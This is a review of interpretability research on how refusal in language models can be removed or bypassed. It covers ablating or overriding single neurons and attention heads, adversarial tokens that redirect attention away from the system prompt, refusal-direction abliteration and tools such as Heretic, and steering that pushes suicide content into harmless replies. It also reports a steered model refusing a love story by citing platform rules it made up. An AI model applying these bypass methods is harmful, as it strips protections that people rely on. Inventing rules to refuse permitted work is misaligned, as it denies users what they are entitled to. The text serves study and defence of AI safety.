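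Removing too many heads makes the results hard to interpret. With 50 heads removed, none of the older Qwen model's replies began with "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by". The share rose to 4% at 100 heads, 36% at 150 and 46% at 200. A judge that looks for harmful content will mark such a reply as safe, so the model can appear to be refusing again when it can no longer process the question. Beyond about 200 heads, the replies were too short or incoherent to use.

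### Comparing the counts

Three of the studies used Llama-2 7B or its chat version, so their results can be roughly compared by counting weights. Wei and colleagues removed 2–3% of the roughly 6.5 billion weights in the matrices of the model's layers, or 130 to 195 million. Each neuron has about 12,000 weights attached to it, so the 20,000 neurons that Chen and colleagues replaced involve about 245 million. Fifty attention heads contain about 105 million. Measured this way, the three results are much closer than "3%", "5%" and "50 heads" suggest, and none of the sets is tiny. Pruning 0.4% of the neurons in a model of this shape would remove only about 17 million weights, although Wu and colleagues did not include Llama 2 in their main comparison.

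The judges differ in ways that this conversion cannot correct. A search for refusal phrases, as used by Wei and colleagues, counts gibberish as a successful attack, while Llama Guard can make the opposite error and count confused output as safe. General damage to a model can also weaken refusal by itself. When Wei and colleagues removed 10% of the weights at random, the model became noticeably less safe as well as less capable. The most convincing removals therefore leave general ability nearly intact, as the six-rank edit does.

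### A necessary set can have unnecessary members

If removing a set of components stops a model from refusing, refusal depended on something in that set, but not necessarily on every member. For example, if either of two neurons can trigger a refusal, the model stops refusing only when both are removed. If refusal needs both neurons, removing either one is enough to stop it. A test that only removes the two together cannot distinguish these cases.

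Wu and colleagues' data suggest that some of the neurons in their sets are redundant. They pruned the chosen neurons in stages, from the earliest layers to the last, and tested the model on HarmBench after each stage. Average attack success was 16.3% with none removed, 19.9% with a quarter removed, 53.9% with half, 79.1% with three quarters and 79.6% with all of them. Removing the last quarter after the others made almost no difference, though those neurons might still matter in a model that had kept the rest.

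Components outside the set can also take over when others fail, so *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* repeats its search after each round to look for backups. Even the smallest successful removal is therefore only an estimate of how much a particular model relies on particular parts. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, got past refusal by changing one neuron. But they set it to a chosen value rather than to zero, so their result does not show that the model needs that neuron to refuse.

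## Why can overriding one neuron do more than removing it?

A part of a model carries a behaviour if its normal activity helps produce that behaviour. It is a control point if changing it can switch the behaviour on or off. A car's handbrake is a control point for the car's movement but does not carry it, since pulling the brake stops the car but removing it does not affect how the car drives. Removing a part tests whether it carries a behaviour, and overriding it tests whether it is a control point. A single neuron can be an excellent control point for refusal and still carry very little of it.

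### Ten parts and a threshold

Suppose ten parts of a model each add 1 to a refusal score when a request is harmful, and the model refuses when the score is above 5. Removing one part lowers the score from 10 to 9, so an attacker has to remove five parts before the model complies. But if the attacker forces one part to output −8, the score drops to 1 and the model complies, even though the other nine parts work normally.

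A signal spread across several parts can therefore survive the removal of one part but still fail when one is overridden. Spreading the same signal across more parts barely helps against overriding. With twenty parts that each add 0.5, the attacker has to remove ten parts instead of five, but can still succeed by forcing a single part to −4.5 instead of −4. Limiting the values each part can take would help more. If no part could go below zero, forcing one down would have no more effect than removing it.

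Neurons in the feed-forward blocks of current models have no such limit. Each neuron adds hw to the residual stream, where h is its activation and w is a fixed vector of output weights. Removing the neuron changes this contribution by −hw, and forcing its activation to a value m changes the contribution by (m − h)w. Both changes lie along w, but the attacker chooses m and can make the change from overriding as large as they like. Overriding a neuron is in effect activation steering along its output weights.

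### One neuron in seven models

Kazemi and colleagues looked for a neuron of this kind in five Qwen3 models and two Llama 3.1 models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored neurons by combining gradients with the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts. In each model, they then forced each of the five highest-scoring neurons to a range of values while the model answered 191 HarmBench requests. They tested the most successful neuron and value on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, which they had not used in the search. They counted an attack as successful if a Claude model judged the reply coherent and not a refusal.

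The table gives averages over the seven models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Method | Attack success (%) | Change in MMLU | Change in GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, fixed value | 91.7 | −8.8 | −1.2 |
| One neuron, value scaled to the prompt | 90.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Directional ablation | 93.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Forcing one neuron in one layer worked almost as well as removing a direction at every layer. With the fixed value, the success rate ranged from 77% in the smallest model to 98% in two others. When Llama Guard 3 classified the replies instead, the three averages were within two points of each other.

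Setting the neuron to a fixed, extreme value badly damaged general knowledge, most of all in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which lost 18.2 points on MMLU. These neurons are almost inactive on harmless prompts, so the fixed value disturbs the model on every exam question. The gentler variant first measures the neuron's natural activation on the prompt. It pushes a strongly active neuron close to the same extreme value but barely changes a nearly inactive one, which explains why the benchmark scores recovered. However, because exam questions seldom activate the neuron, the scores don't measure how much the full push harms the quality of answers to harmful requests.

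In six of the models, the forced value was about 3 to 9 times the neuron's average size on harmful prompts, with the opposite sign. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it was about 35 times the usual size. Kazemi and colleagues call this suppressing the neuron, but it goes much further than removing it, which means setting its value to zero. Their search included zero, and it was not the best value for any model.

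An attack that only removes neurons seems to need dozens of them. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitBreak*, removed neurons one at a time and rescored the remaining candidates after each removal. Across ten models, the search stopped after 29 to 150 neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting 38 of about 459,000 neurons to zero gave an attack success rate of 93% on JailbreakBench. Overriding one neuron in the same model gave 96% or 98%, depending on the judge.

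Ying and colleagues found that removing some neurons had little effect on its own but a large effect after others had been removed, as expected if several neurons can do the same job. A search that scores each neuron only in the intact model misses this and may need to remove more neurons. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), for example, removing 0.1% of feed-forward activations, equivalent to several hundred neurons, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 90% to 34%. Removing the smaller sets sometimes did harm too, with Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K falling from 52.5% to 39.8%.

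A model can also have several neurons that control refusal. In Qwen3-14B, Kazemi and colleagues found two more that could each switch it off, so protecting only the first would not be enough. Forcing the first neuron in the opposite direction made the model refuse to write a three-sentence love story, citing platform rules it had made up. That is a single example, though the paper also reports neurons that bring a harmful topic into harmless writing when amplified.

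### What the neuron does when nobody forces it

Kazemi and colleagues ran the models on 20,000 passages of ordinary text to see what the chosen neurons respond to. In most of the Qwen3 models, the neuron responded most strongly to sexually explicit material, and in the larger Llama it responded to organised crime and fraud. Yet overriding these neurons stopped the models from refusing many kinds of harmful request. The topics that activate a neuron most strongly are evidently a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour someone can control through it.

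The neurons' output weights are also only loosely aligned with the refusal direction. In two of the seven models, the chosen neuron was the best aligned in its layer, but the cosine similarities were only 0.17 and 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is more than chance would produce, but changing the neuron's value still shifts the model's activations mostly in other directions. That may be one reason why setting the neuron to a fixed value harmed general ability so much more than directional ablation did.

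Kazemi and colleagues found that part of the signal was there before safety training. In the base versions of four Qwen3 models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants, the same neuron already largely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In three of the base models it responded to the harmful words, and in the fourth it responded at the start of the continuation. In the chat versions it responded most clearly at the template tokens just before the reply. This suggests that safety training connected an existing signal to refusal instead of creating a new one. But as with the refusal direction, some of the separation may reflect topic or wording.

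Kazemi and colleagues ran a tougher test on XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones written to look harmful, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program. They used the neuron's activation to detect harmful prompts, without overriding it. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

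In Llama-3.1-8B, the single neuron scored 0.969, close to the 0.975 of Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model. The neuron caught 95% of the harmful prompts, compared with 83% for Llama Guard, but 15% of the prompts it flagged were safe, compared with 5% for Llama Guard. These percentages use the best threshold for the neuron, which a real system would have to choose in advance. The neurons in the other six models scored between 0.853 and 0.906.

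A host could use the neuron to screen prompts with little extra compute, because the model already calculates the neuron's activation. This screening wouldn't protect against someone who can change the activations. The neuron's accuracy in screening prompts also doesn't show that refusal depends on it.

### Redirecting attention heads instead of removing them

Interfering with attention heads can also do more than removing them. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, studied a Llama 3, a Mistral and a Gemma 2 model, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each head by the share of its attention that falls on the system prompt while the model writes its reply. They reasoned that a model has to attend to its safety instructions to follow them, and called the highest-scoring heads safety heads.

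Setting the output of up to 20 of these heads to zero eliminated at most one refusal in each model, out of 39 in Mistral, 49 in Llama and 50 in Gemma. Doing the same to 20 other heads chosen at random changed nothing.

Next they left the heads in place and redirected their attention. The attack, which they call attention redistribution, places five tokens before the user's message. The tokens look like nonsense, but an automated search has chosen them to draw attention away from the system prompt. It works because a head's attention weights always sum to 1. Suppose the existing tokens have a combined raw weight of T, and the added tokens have a combined raw weight of N. The share of attention on the system prompt then becomes

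new share = old share × T / (T + N)

If N is three times T, a share of 8% falls to 2%. In one example from Mistral, a head gave 76% of its attention to the system prompt. With the added tokens present, it gave 74% to them instead, and the model answered a request that it had refused before.

Attention redistribution turned refusals into answers for 36% of 200 HarmBench requests in Mistral, 30% in Llama and 1% in Gemma. The attacker needs the model's weights to find the tokens, but can then enter those tokens as ordinary text.

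Srivastava and Panda attribute the difference to what each head writes to the residual stream. When a head is removed, it writes nothing, and other parts supply enough of the signal for the model to refuse. A redirected head still writes, but from the wrong tokens, and later layers cannot distinguish this output from normal output. In the ten-part example, redirecting a head is like forcing a part to a false value instead of setting it to zero.

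The comparison is imperfect because the main attack aimed at all heads in the three highest-scoring layers, not just the 20 that the removal test used. The added tokens can also affect every other head in the model. In a small trial on ten prompts, a version aimed at exactly those 20 heads changed about as many answers as the main attack, which supports the explanation. But in the same trial, tokens chosen only to make the model comply, without regard to attention, changed no answers in Llama and four in Mistral, as many as the main attack did there. The evidence that attention is the cause is therefore stronger for Llama than for Mistral.

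Replies were counted as refusals if they contained any of a set of refusal phrases. This can inflate the success rate, contrary to what Srivastava and Panda argue, because a model may decline without using any of the phrases, as Kazemi and colleagues point out.

### Why other studies found that removing heads does matter

The result seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that switching off about 20 to 50 heads can break refusal. One reason is that Huang's group used the refusal direction to rank heads for each prompt, while Srivastava and Panda used one fixed list based on attention to the system prompt. A head may attend to the system prompt for reasons unrelated to safety, and a model with safety training may refuse without using any instructions there.

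An older study helps to explain the rest of the difference. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of disabling heads in the 7B chat version of Llama 2. They either shrank a head's output almost to zero or flattened its attention, so that it gave equal weight to every token up to that point. They describe both as removal, but a head with flattened attention still writes to the residual stream. It writes an average over all those tokens instead of picking out the ones that matter.

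For one fixed list of heads, they chose those that most changed the model's internal representation of harmful prompts. They also made a separate choice for each prompt, based on how much disabling a head changed the reply. The results of the three studies fit together better when the table separates the choice of heads from the way they were disabled:

| Study | Choice of heads | Treatment | Effect |
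|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Panda | Fixed list | Up to 20 muted | At most one refusal lost per model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fixed list | 1–5 muted | Attack success up 0–2 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | Separate for each prompt | 1–5 muted | Up 22–30 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fixed list | 1–5 flattened | Up 63–68 points |
| Huang and colleagues | Separate for each prompt | About 20–50 muted | Harmful answers much more common |

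Muting a short fixed list of attention heads did almost nothing in either study. Muting more heads, or heads chosen for the particular prompt, had a larger effect. Flattening attention had the greatest effect in the study by Zhou and colleagues, which fits the idea that a misleading head does more harm than a missing one. However, the search picked almost entirely different heads for muting and for flattening, which may explain part of the difference.

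Muting some attention heads makes a model refuse more. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found heads in reasoning models that reduce refusal, and weakening a small share of them brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. If a test removes both these heads and heads that support refusal, their effects can partly cancel out.

### How later layers make up for a missing part

In the ten-part example, the other nine parts stayed the same when one was removed, but in real models the remaining parts often change because later layers respond to the output of earlier ones. When that response makes up for some of the loss, researchers call it self-repair.

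McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a model with 7 billion parameters compensates for a removed part when completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on an unrelated prompt, which removed the useful information. A later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked answer, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a model at random during training, so dropout cannot be the cause.

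Single heads show the effect too. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair has restored the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this in several model families on general text. Repair varied greatly from one word to the next. It was usually partial, but sometimes it more than made up for the loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the final matrix. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

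McGrath and colleagues warn that, because of self-repair, a component can be important even if removing it has little effect. Self-repair may also explain some differences between models, since Young notes that a model with stronger self-repair would keep more of its refusals after the same abliteration. But neither Young nor Srivastava and Panda measured self-repair, and the models in the head-removal test may have kept refusing because other parts were already contributing enough.

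Self-repair can also resist overriding, up to a point. In the ten-part example, if later layers restore 70% of any loss, removing one part leaves a score of 9.7. Forcing that part to −8 instead takes 9 off the total, but later layers restore 6.3, so the model still refuses with a score of 7.3. To stop the refusal, the attacker has to force the part to about −16, which lowers the score to 4.9. As long as the repair is incomplete, a larger push can overcome it, but is also more likely to damage the model's other abilities.

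It is unclear whether real models keep compensating for such large pushes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measured the response by putting removal and overriding on a single scale. In each of four models, the paper found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's preference for the right answer when it judged statements true or false. It varied these neurons on a scale where 1 is the normal activation on a statement, −1 is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between the two.

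Most of the later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested responded linearly, with no sign of a backup that switches on when the main neuron fails. Many already counteracted the main neuron in the intact model. If a neuron adds 10 and a later component subtracts 3 in response, the total is 7. Removing the neuron also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 7 instead of 10. The smaller drop looks like repair, although no backup has taken over. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely, and it is not yet known whether this one extends beyond the tasks tested.

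The response was linear only between 1 and −1, and levelled off beyond that range. A refusal neuron barely activates on harmless prompts, so setting it to zero on a harmful one corresponds to about −1 on this scale. Based on the average activations that Kazemi and colleagues report, their forced values correspond to roughly −7 to −19 in six models and −70 in the largest. If compensation for refusal levels off in the same way, it would fall far short of offsetting changes that large.

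## Is refusal one direction or several, and are newer models harder to edit?

Removing one direction stops many models from refusing, but other directions may matter too. If removing a different direction would also stop refusal, protecting just one will not stop an attacker. If newer models rely on several directions together, an edit that removes only one may leave much of their refusal intact.

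### Searching for more directions

Arditi and colleagues calculated their direction from averages, which gives only one candidate for each layer and token position. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues started from a random direction. They used gradients to adjust it step by step to meet much the same criteria Arditi and colleagues used to choose among their candidates.

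Removing the directions found this way was about as effective as removing the averaged ones, and did less damage. Across seven models, TruthfulQA scores fell about 40% less on average. Some of the damage from abliteration therefore seems to come from how the direction is estimated, not from the loss of refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole families of directions. They trained a set of directions b₁, …, b_N, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, so that every combination

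r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

would also control refusal. Such a family is called a refusal cone, and N is its number of dimensions.

A small example shows why the weights cannot be negative. Suppose a harmful request produces an activation with a component of 3 along each of b₁ and b₂. Removing the direction 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂, which lies in the cone, leaves components of 0.48 and −0.36, so most of the signal disappears. Removing 0.6b₁ − 0.8b₂, which lies outside the cone, leaves 3.36 and 2.52, so most of the signal remains.

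Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, more of these directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models. The infinitely many directions in a cone are mixtures of a few basic ones, so they don't give a model infinitely many ways to refuse.

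### Why directions at right angles can still affect each other

If directions r and v are at right angles, removing v from an activation does not change the activation's component along r at that point in the model. The removal can still change the component along r in later layers, because what a layer adds along one direction can depend on its input along another.

Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along direction r and 0 along direction v, and a later layer adds half of the r component to the v component. Normally, the v component becomes 2. If someone removes the r component before that layer, the v component stays at 0, even though the two directions are at right angles.

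Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in real models. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the averaged direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if removing one does not change how closely the activations line up with the other at any layer.

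They still found several directions that came close to passing this test and weakened refusal when removed, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more worked better than removing the averaged direction. Removing several averaged directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. This is good evidence that the independent directions contribute to refusal in different ways, but the experiment that removed them together covered only one small model.

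The search may also have missed some differences between directions, because it trained all of them towards the same example answers, which came from the model with its averaged direction removed. And a direction that controls refusal when someone changes it may do little in normal use, like the single neurons that stop refusal only when forced to extreme values. To test whether input text could affect one of the independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues trained adversarial suffixes to weaken it. The suffixes got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. But the training also rewarded them for making the model comply, so weakening the direction may not be the only reason they worked.

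### Removing several related directions

The directions do not have to be at right angles. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, looked for closely related ones with a self-organising map, a method that places a grid of points so that they cover a cloud of data. For each activation x, the method moves every grid point w a little closer:

new w = w + αθ(x − w)

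Here α sets the step size, and θ is largest for the grid point closest to x and shrinks with grid distance from that point. A single point settles near the average of the data, so subtracting the harmless average gives roughly the direction that Arditi and colleagues used. Piras and colleagues used 16 points on harmful prompts, which gave 16 directions. An automated search then chose two to seven of them to remove together.

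The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on 159 HarmBench requests. The last column shows the best result for any number of directions from two to seven.

| Model | Unedited | One averaged direction | Two directions | Best of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.0 | 15.1 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 45.6 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 91.8 |
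| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.5 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 93.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1 | 78.0 | 89.3 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 38.9 | 93.1 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B, trained to resist attacks | 0.0 | 5.0 | 16.4 | 25.8 |

Removing several directions worked better than removing the averaged one in all eight models, but the comparison favours removing several. The search chose the sets that produced the most harmful answers on a separate group of HarmBench prompts, while the averaged direction had no such tuning. A fairer test would also have searched for the best single direction among the 16. The averaged direction may also have been a weak baseline, since removing it never succeeded on Llama-2 7B, where Arditi and colleagues had reported a 22.6% success rate.

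Young's 2026 study compared methods that remove one direction with methods that remove several, giving each a search of the same length on ten models. In all ten, an adapted version of the self-organising-map method, which removes several directions, left less refusal than simply removing one. But in seven of them, a more careful one-direction method left even less. Before editing the weights, that method removes the part of the direction that lies along the average harmless activation, and afterwards it restores each row of the weights to its original size. Young's adaptation differed from the original self-organising-map method in several ways and may understate what that method can do. Even so, how an edit removes a direction seems to matter as much as how many directions it removes.

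### One control for many kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information or a task they cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters (a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen). The directions were clearly different. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

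Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unmodified models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to between 92% and 100%. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a much weaker effect in Llama and left Qwen's rates at about 50%.

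The results at lower strengths are more informative, because the directions have little room to differ when a model refuses nearly everything. At lower strengths, refusals of harmful and harmless requests also rose together along a similar path for every direction, but the wording of the refusals differed. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

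Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of units active across many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a topic or style. The directions may have similar effects because they are different mixtures that all draw on this core.

Removing the directions gave less uniform results. A direction calculated from one kind of refusal usually stopped only a small share of refusals on a mixed set of prompts. In Gemma, none stopped more than 14.1%. But a single direction calculated from all 11 kinds stopped 81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. Evidently one direction can stop most refusals if the prompts used to find it are varied enough. The contrast may be overstated, because the paper also reports that removing the safety direction made refusals collapse on most safety categories, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures for that direction.

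Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked directly how many directions are needed. They removed one, two, three or five directions from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, removing k of them means

h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − … − (h · u_k)u_k

For refusals that came from safety training, one direction was enough to switch refusal on or off, and using more added little. But different directions could each do this. Wang and colleagues extracted directions using three methods. All three methods produced an effective direction in Qwen, and two did in Llama.

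Refusals that came from an instruction were much harder to control. When the models were told to refuse every request, removing even five directions calculated from these refusals left Llama still refusing and made Qwen's replies incoherent. This may help explain why a system prompt kept abliterated Llama 2 models from answering most harmful requests. However, when Wang and colleagues told their two models to refuse only harmful requests, removing one safety direction still stopped the refusals.

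In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found a similar direction in Falcon-Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer and carries information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. They also translated a transformer's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba's activations, using a map learned from prompts given to both models. Removing the translated direction raised attack success about as much as removing Falcon-Mamba's own, while removing a random direction had a much smaller effect.

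### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions. If so, a model could recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, which would reconcile the earlier findings on adversarial suffixes.

Bosco and Srinivasan also found that detecting harm and controlling refusal can require different directions. In Falcon-Mamba, they could control refusal by amplifying the average difference between harmful and harmless activations, but not by amplifying the direction that a trained classifier used to detect harmful prompts.

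The quality of the estimate also depends on where in the network it comes from. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a direction calculated from the output of an attention block, before it joined the residual stream, made the models refuse disguised harmful requests, while one calculated from the stream itself made their replies break down. Bosco and Srinivasan found that adding the same direction with equal strength at either place had about the same effect, so the difference came from the estimate. This is not a general rule, since Arditi and colleagues found working directions in the stream, but a failed edit may only mean that the estimate was poor.

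The harm direction also affects the reasons a model gives for refusing. Khindkar and Povarova added it in Gemma 2 9B when the model was asked for its system prompt, a request it already refused. The model mostly kept refusing, but talked about danger and illegality instead of describing itself as a language model. Its use of terms from a list of safety language rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 when they added a random direction of the same size.

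In the same model, switching off 250 autoencoder units linked to harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, while refusals of questions about the model itself stayed at 100%. Switching off units linked to questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. These tests used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the two kinds of refusal depend on partly different features.

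### Differences between subjects

If refusal also differs by subject, an edit might remove it for one subject and leave it in place for others. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, tried this with cybersecurity. They work for Cracken AI, a company that wants models without refusals for authorised security testing. They looked for a direction specific to harmful cybersecurity requests by comparing those requests with harmless questions on the same technical topics, so that the topic would largely cancel out.

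The clearest result came from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. On the company's own prompts, the edit reduced refusal of cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7%, while the model still refused all 16 requests for explicit content. On prompts from public benchmarks, the effect was smaller and less selective. Refusal fell from 88% to 51% for cybercrime, from 98% to 74% for misinformation, and from 100% to 88% for chemical and biological topics.

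Across 24 models, the average refusal rate fell most for misinformation, by 22.3 percentage points. It fell by 15.5 points for cybercrime and by 8.2 points for copyright, the smallest drop. Some models hardly changed, while others lost refusal in every subject. Hadetskyi and colleagues suggest that some subjects need a smaller edit. They counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which may overstate the drop.

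### How both views can be right

A model can represent refusal along several directions and still stop refusing when it loses one of them. Suppose two directions add to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the score is above 5. If a harmful request adds 3 along each direction, the score is 6, and removing either direction lowers it to 3. A researcher who tests only one direction will see the refusal stop and may miss the other direction. Adding 6 along either direction makes the model refuse a harmless request, which is why steering with different directions can produce the same behaviour.

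A more alarming request might add 7 along each direction. Removing one direction leaves a score of 7, so the model still refuses, but removing both brings the score to zero. On a test set with both kinds of request, removing one direction would work fairly well and removing two would work better. The model would first stop refusing requests on subjects with a weaker signal. None of these studies measured such a threshold, and real models also have the interactions between layers described earlier. Still, the example shows that the main findings do not contradict each other.

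The number of refusal directions in a model is a poor measure of its safety, because training that adds new directions helps only if those left after an edit are still enough to produce a refusal.

### Comparing older and newer releases

Heretic's developer says removing directions works less and less well on new models. The automated abliteration tool's newer default method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, adjusts selected weight matrices so that their outputs on harmful prompts move towards those on harmless prompts, while the harmless-prompt outputs stay about the same. This method can also remove refusal that is spread over many directions, because it does not depend on finding a refusal direction, though the size of the adjustment limits how much it can remove.

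Young tested the developer's claim on five pairs of older and newer models. Each method had 100 trials per model to find a good edit, and Young limited how much the edit could change the start of replies to harmless prompts. Young then gave the edited models 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used, and judged the replies with WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals.

The table shows how much more often the newer model refused than the older one, in percentage points. A negative number means the newer model refused less often. The direction-based column averages three methods, or four for the last pair.

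| Older and newer model | Unedited | Direction-based edits | Arbitrary-Rank Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer models were not consistently harder to edit. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. The two unedited models refused about equally often, but after direction-based edits the newer one still refused far more often. Young corrected only one method for the extra normalisation step in these models, and the gap for that method was still 57 points. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused more often before editing but not afterwards.

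The small direction-based increase in the Gemma pair depends on the choice of prompts. It came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, on which the newer model's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older model's. On the 772 prompts from public test sets, the newer model's rate was 6.8 points lower.

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation left Olmo-3.1 refusing 10.8% of the harmful prompts, compared with 41.7% to 68.3% after the direction-based edits. We would expect this if the model's refusal were spread over more directions. But the method can also make larger changes to each matrix and searches for them differently, and Young did not measure how many directions the model uses. The models in each pair also differ in size, design and training, so their release dates may not explain any of these gaps.

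Most of the results could also be due to chance in the search. Young ran each method only once on the eight larger models. On the small Qwen pair, a second run changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2 points. It also reduced the gap after Arbitrary-Rank Ablation from 14.2 points to zero. Only the OLMo pair's increase after direction-based edits clearly exceeded this variation by both of Young's estimates. No human checked WildGuard's judgements.

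The limited search also makes the models look harder to edit than they are. A version of Olmo-3.1 edited and published by someone else refused 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for Young's best edit. For Qwen3.8-27B, a published version refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0%. Both published versions had average scores on ability tests within one point of the original models' scores. On the larger models, Young's direction-based searches took a median of 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU, and those for Arbitrary-Rank Ablation took 81 minutes, so an attacker could easily search for longer.

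## Can steering suppress or force other concepts?

Researchers have used steering not only to change refusal but also to bring an unrequested topic into a reply and to make a model more or less likely to cheat on a programming task. Steering along many directions chosen for harmless purposes also weakens refusal, and their overlap with the refusal direction only partly explains why.

### Forcing a topic with one neuron

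Besides the single neurons that can switch refusal off, Kazemi and colleagues looked for neurons that could introduce a harmful topic. They read the passages of ordinary text that most strongly activated individual neurons. In each of three Qwen3 models (1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters), they picked one neuron whose top passages were mostly about suicide and self-harm. They then added a constant to that neuron's activation at every token while the model answered 20 harmless prompts, such as a request for a poem about the ocean.

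A judge model checked whether each reply mentioned suicide, was coherent, and still answered the prompt. As the researchers raised the steering strength, nearly all 20 prompts eventually produced a reply that mentioned suicide. For most prompts, at least one of these replies was also coherent and relevant, with the topic worked into the requested poem or story.

These counts are cumulative. Once any strength had worked on a prompt, that prompt stayed in the count at every higher strength, so the total could never fall. We can't tell from these counts how many of the 20 replies would change at one fixed strength, or how many became incoherent at the highest strengths.

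Kazemi and colleagues suggest that such neurons encode the harmful knowledge itself, but amplifying a neuron shows only that it is a control point for the topic, not that the knowledge depends on it. The experiment covered one topic in one model family, and nobody knows how many other harmful topics have a neuron like this.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder units

Searching for a concept's neuron by reading text is slow, and many concepts may not have one. A sparse autoencoder provides tens of thousands of candidate steering directions at once, one for each unit. Steering with a unit means adding its decoder column to the activations.

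People usually choose a unit by its label, which describes the text that activates it, but adding the unit's direction may not produce that concept. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) therefore ignores the labels and combines many units. The method measures how often each unit is active on examples of the desired text, then calculates which mixture of units should move the model's activity towards that pattern.

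Morise tested this by asking Llama 3.1 8B to write one question about each of 200 topics. The prompt did not specify a type of question, so only the steering pushed the model towards one of seven types. At the best steering strengths, a judge model matched more than 90% of the questions to the intended type for consequences, implementation, evidence and alternatives. The figure was about 70% for criteria and for causes, and about 60% for scope. Steering beat a written instruction on most types in both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

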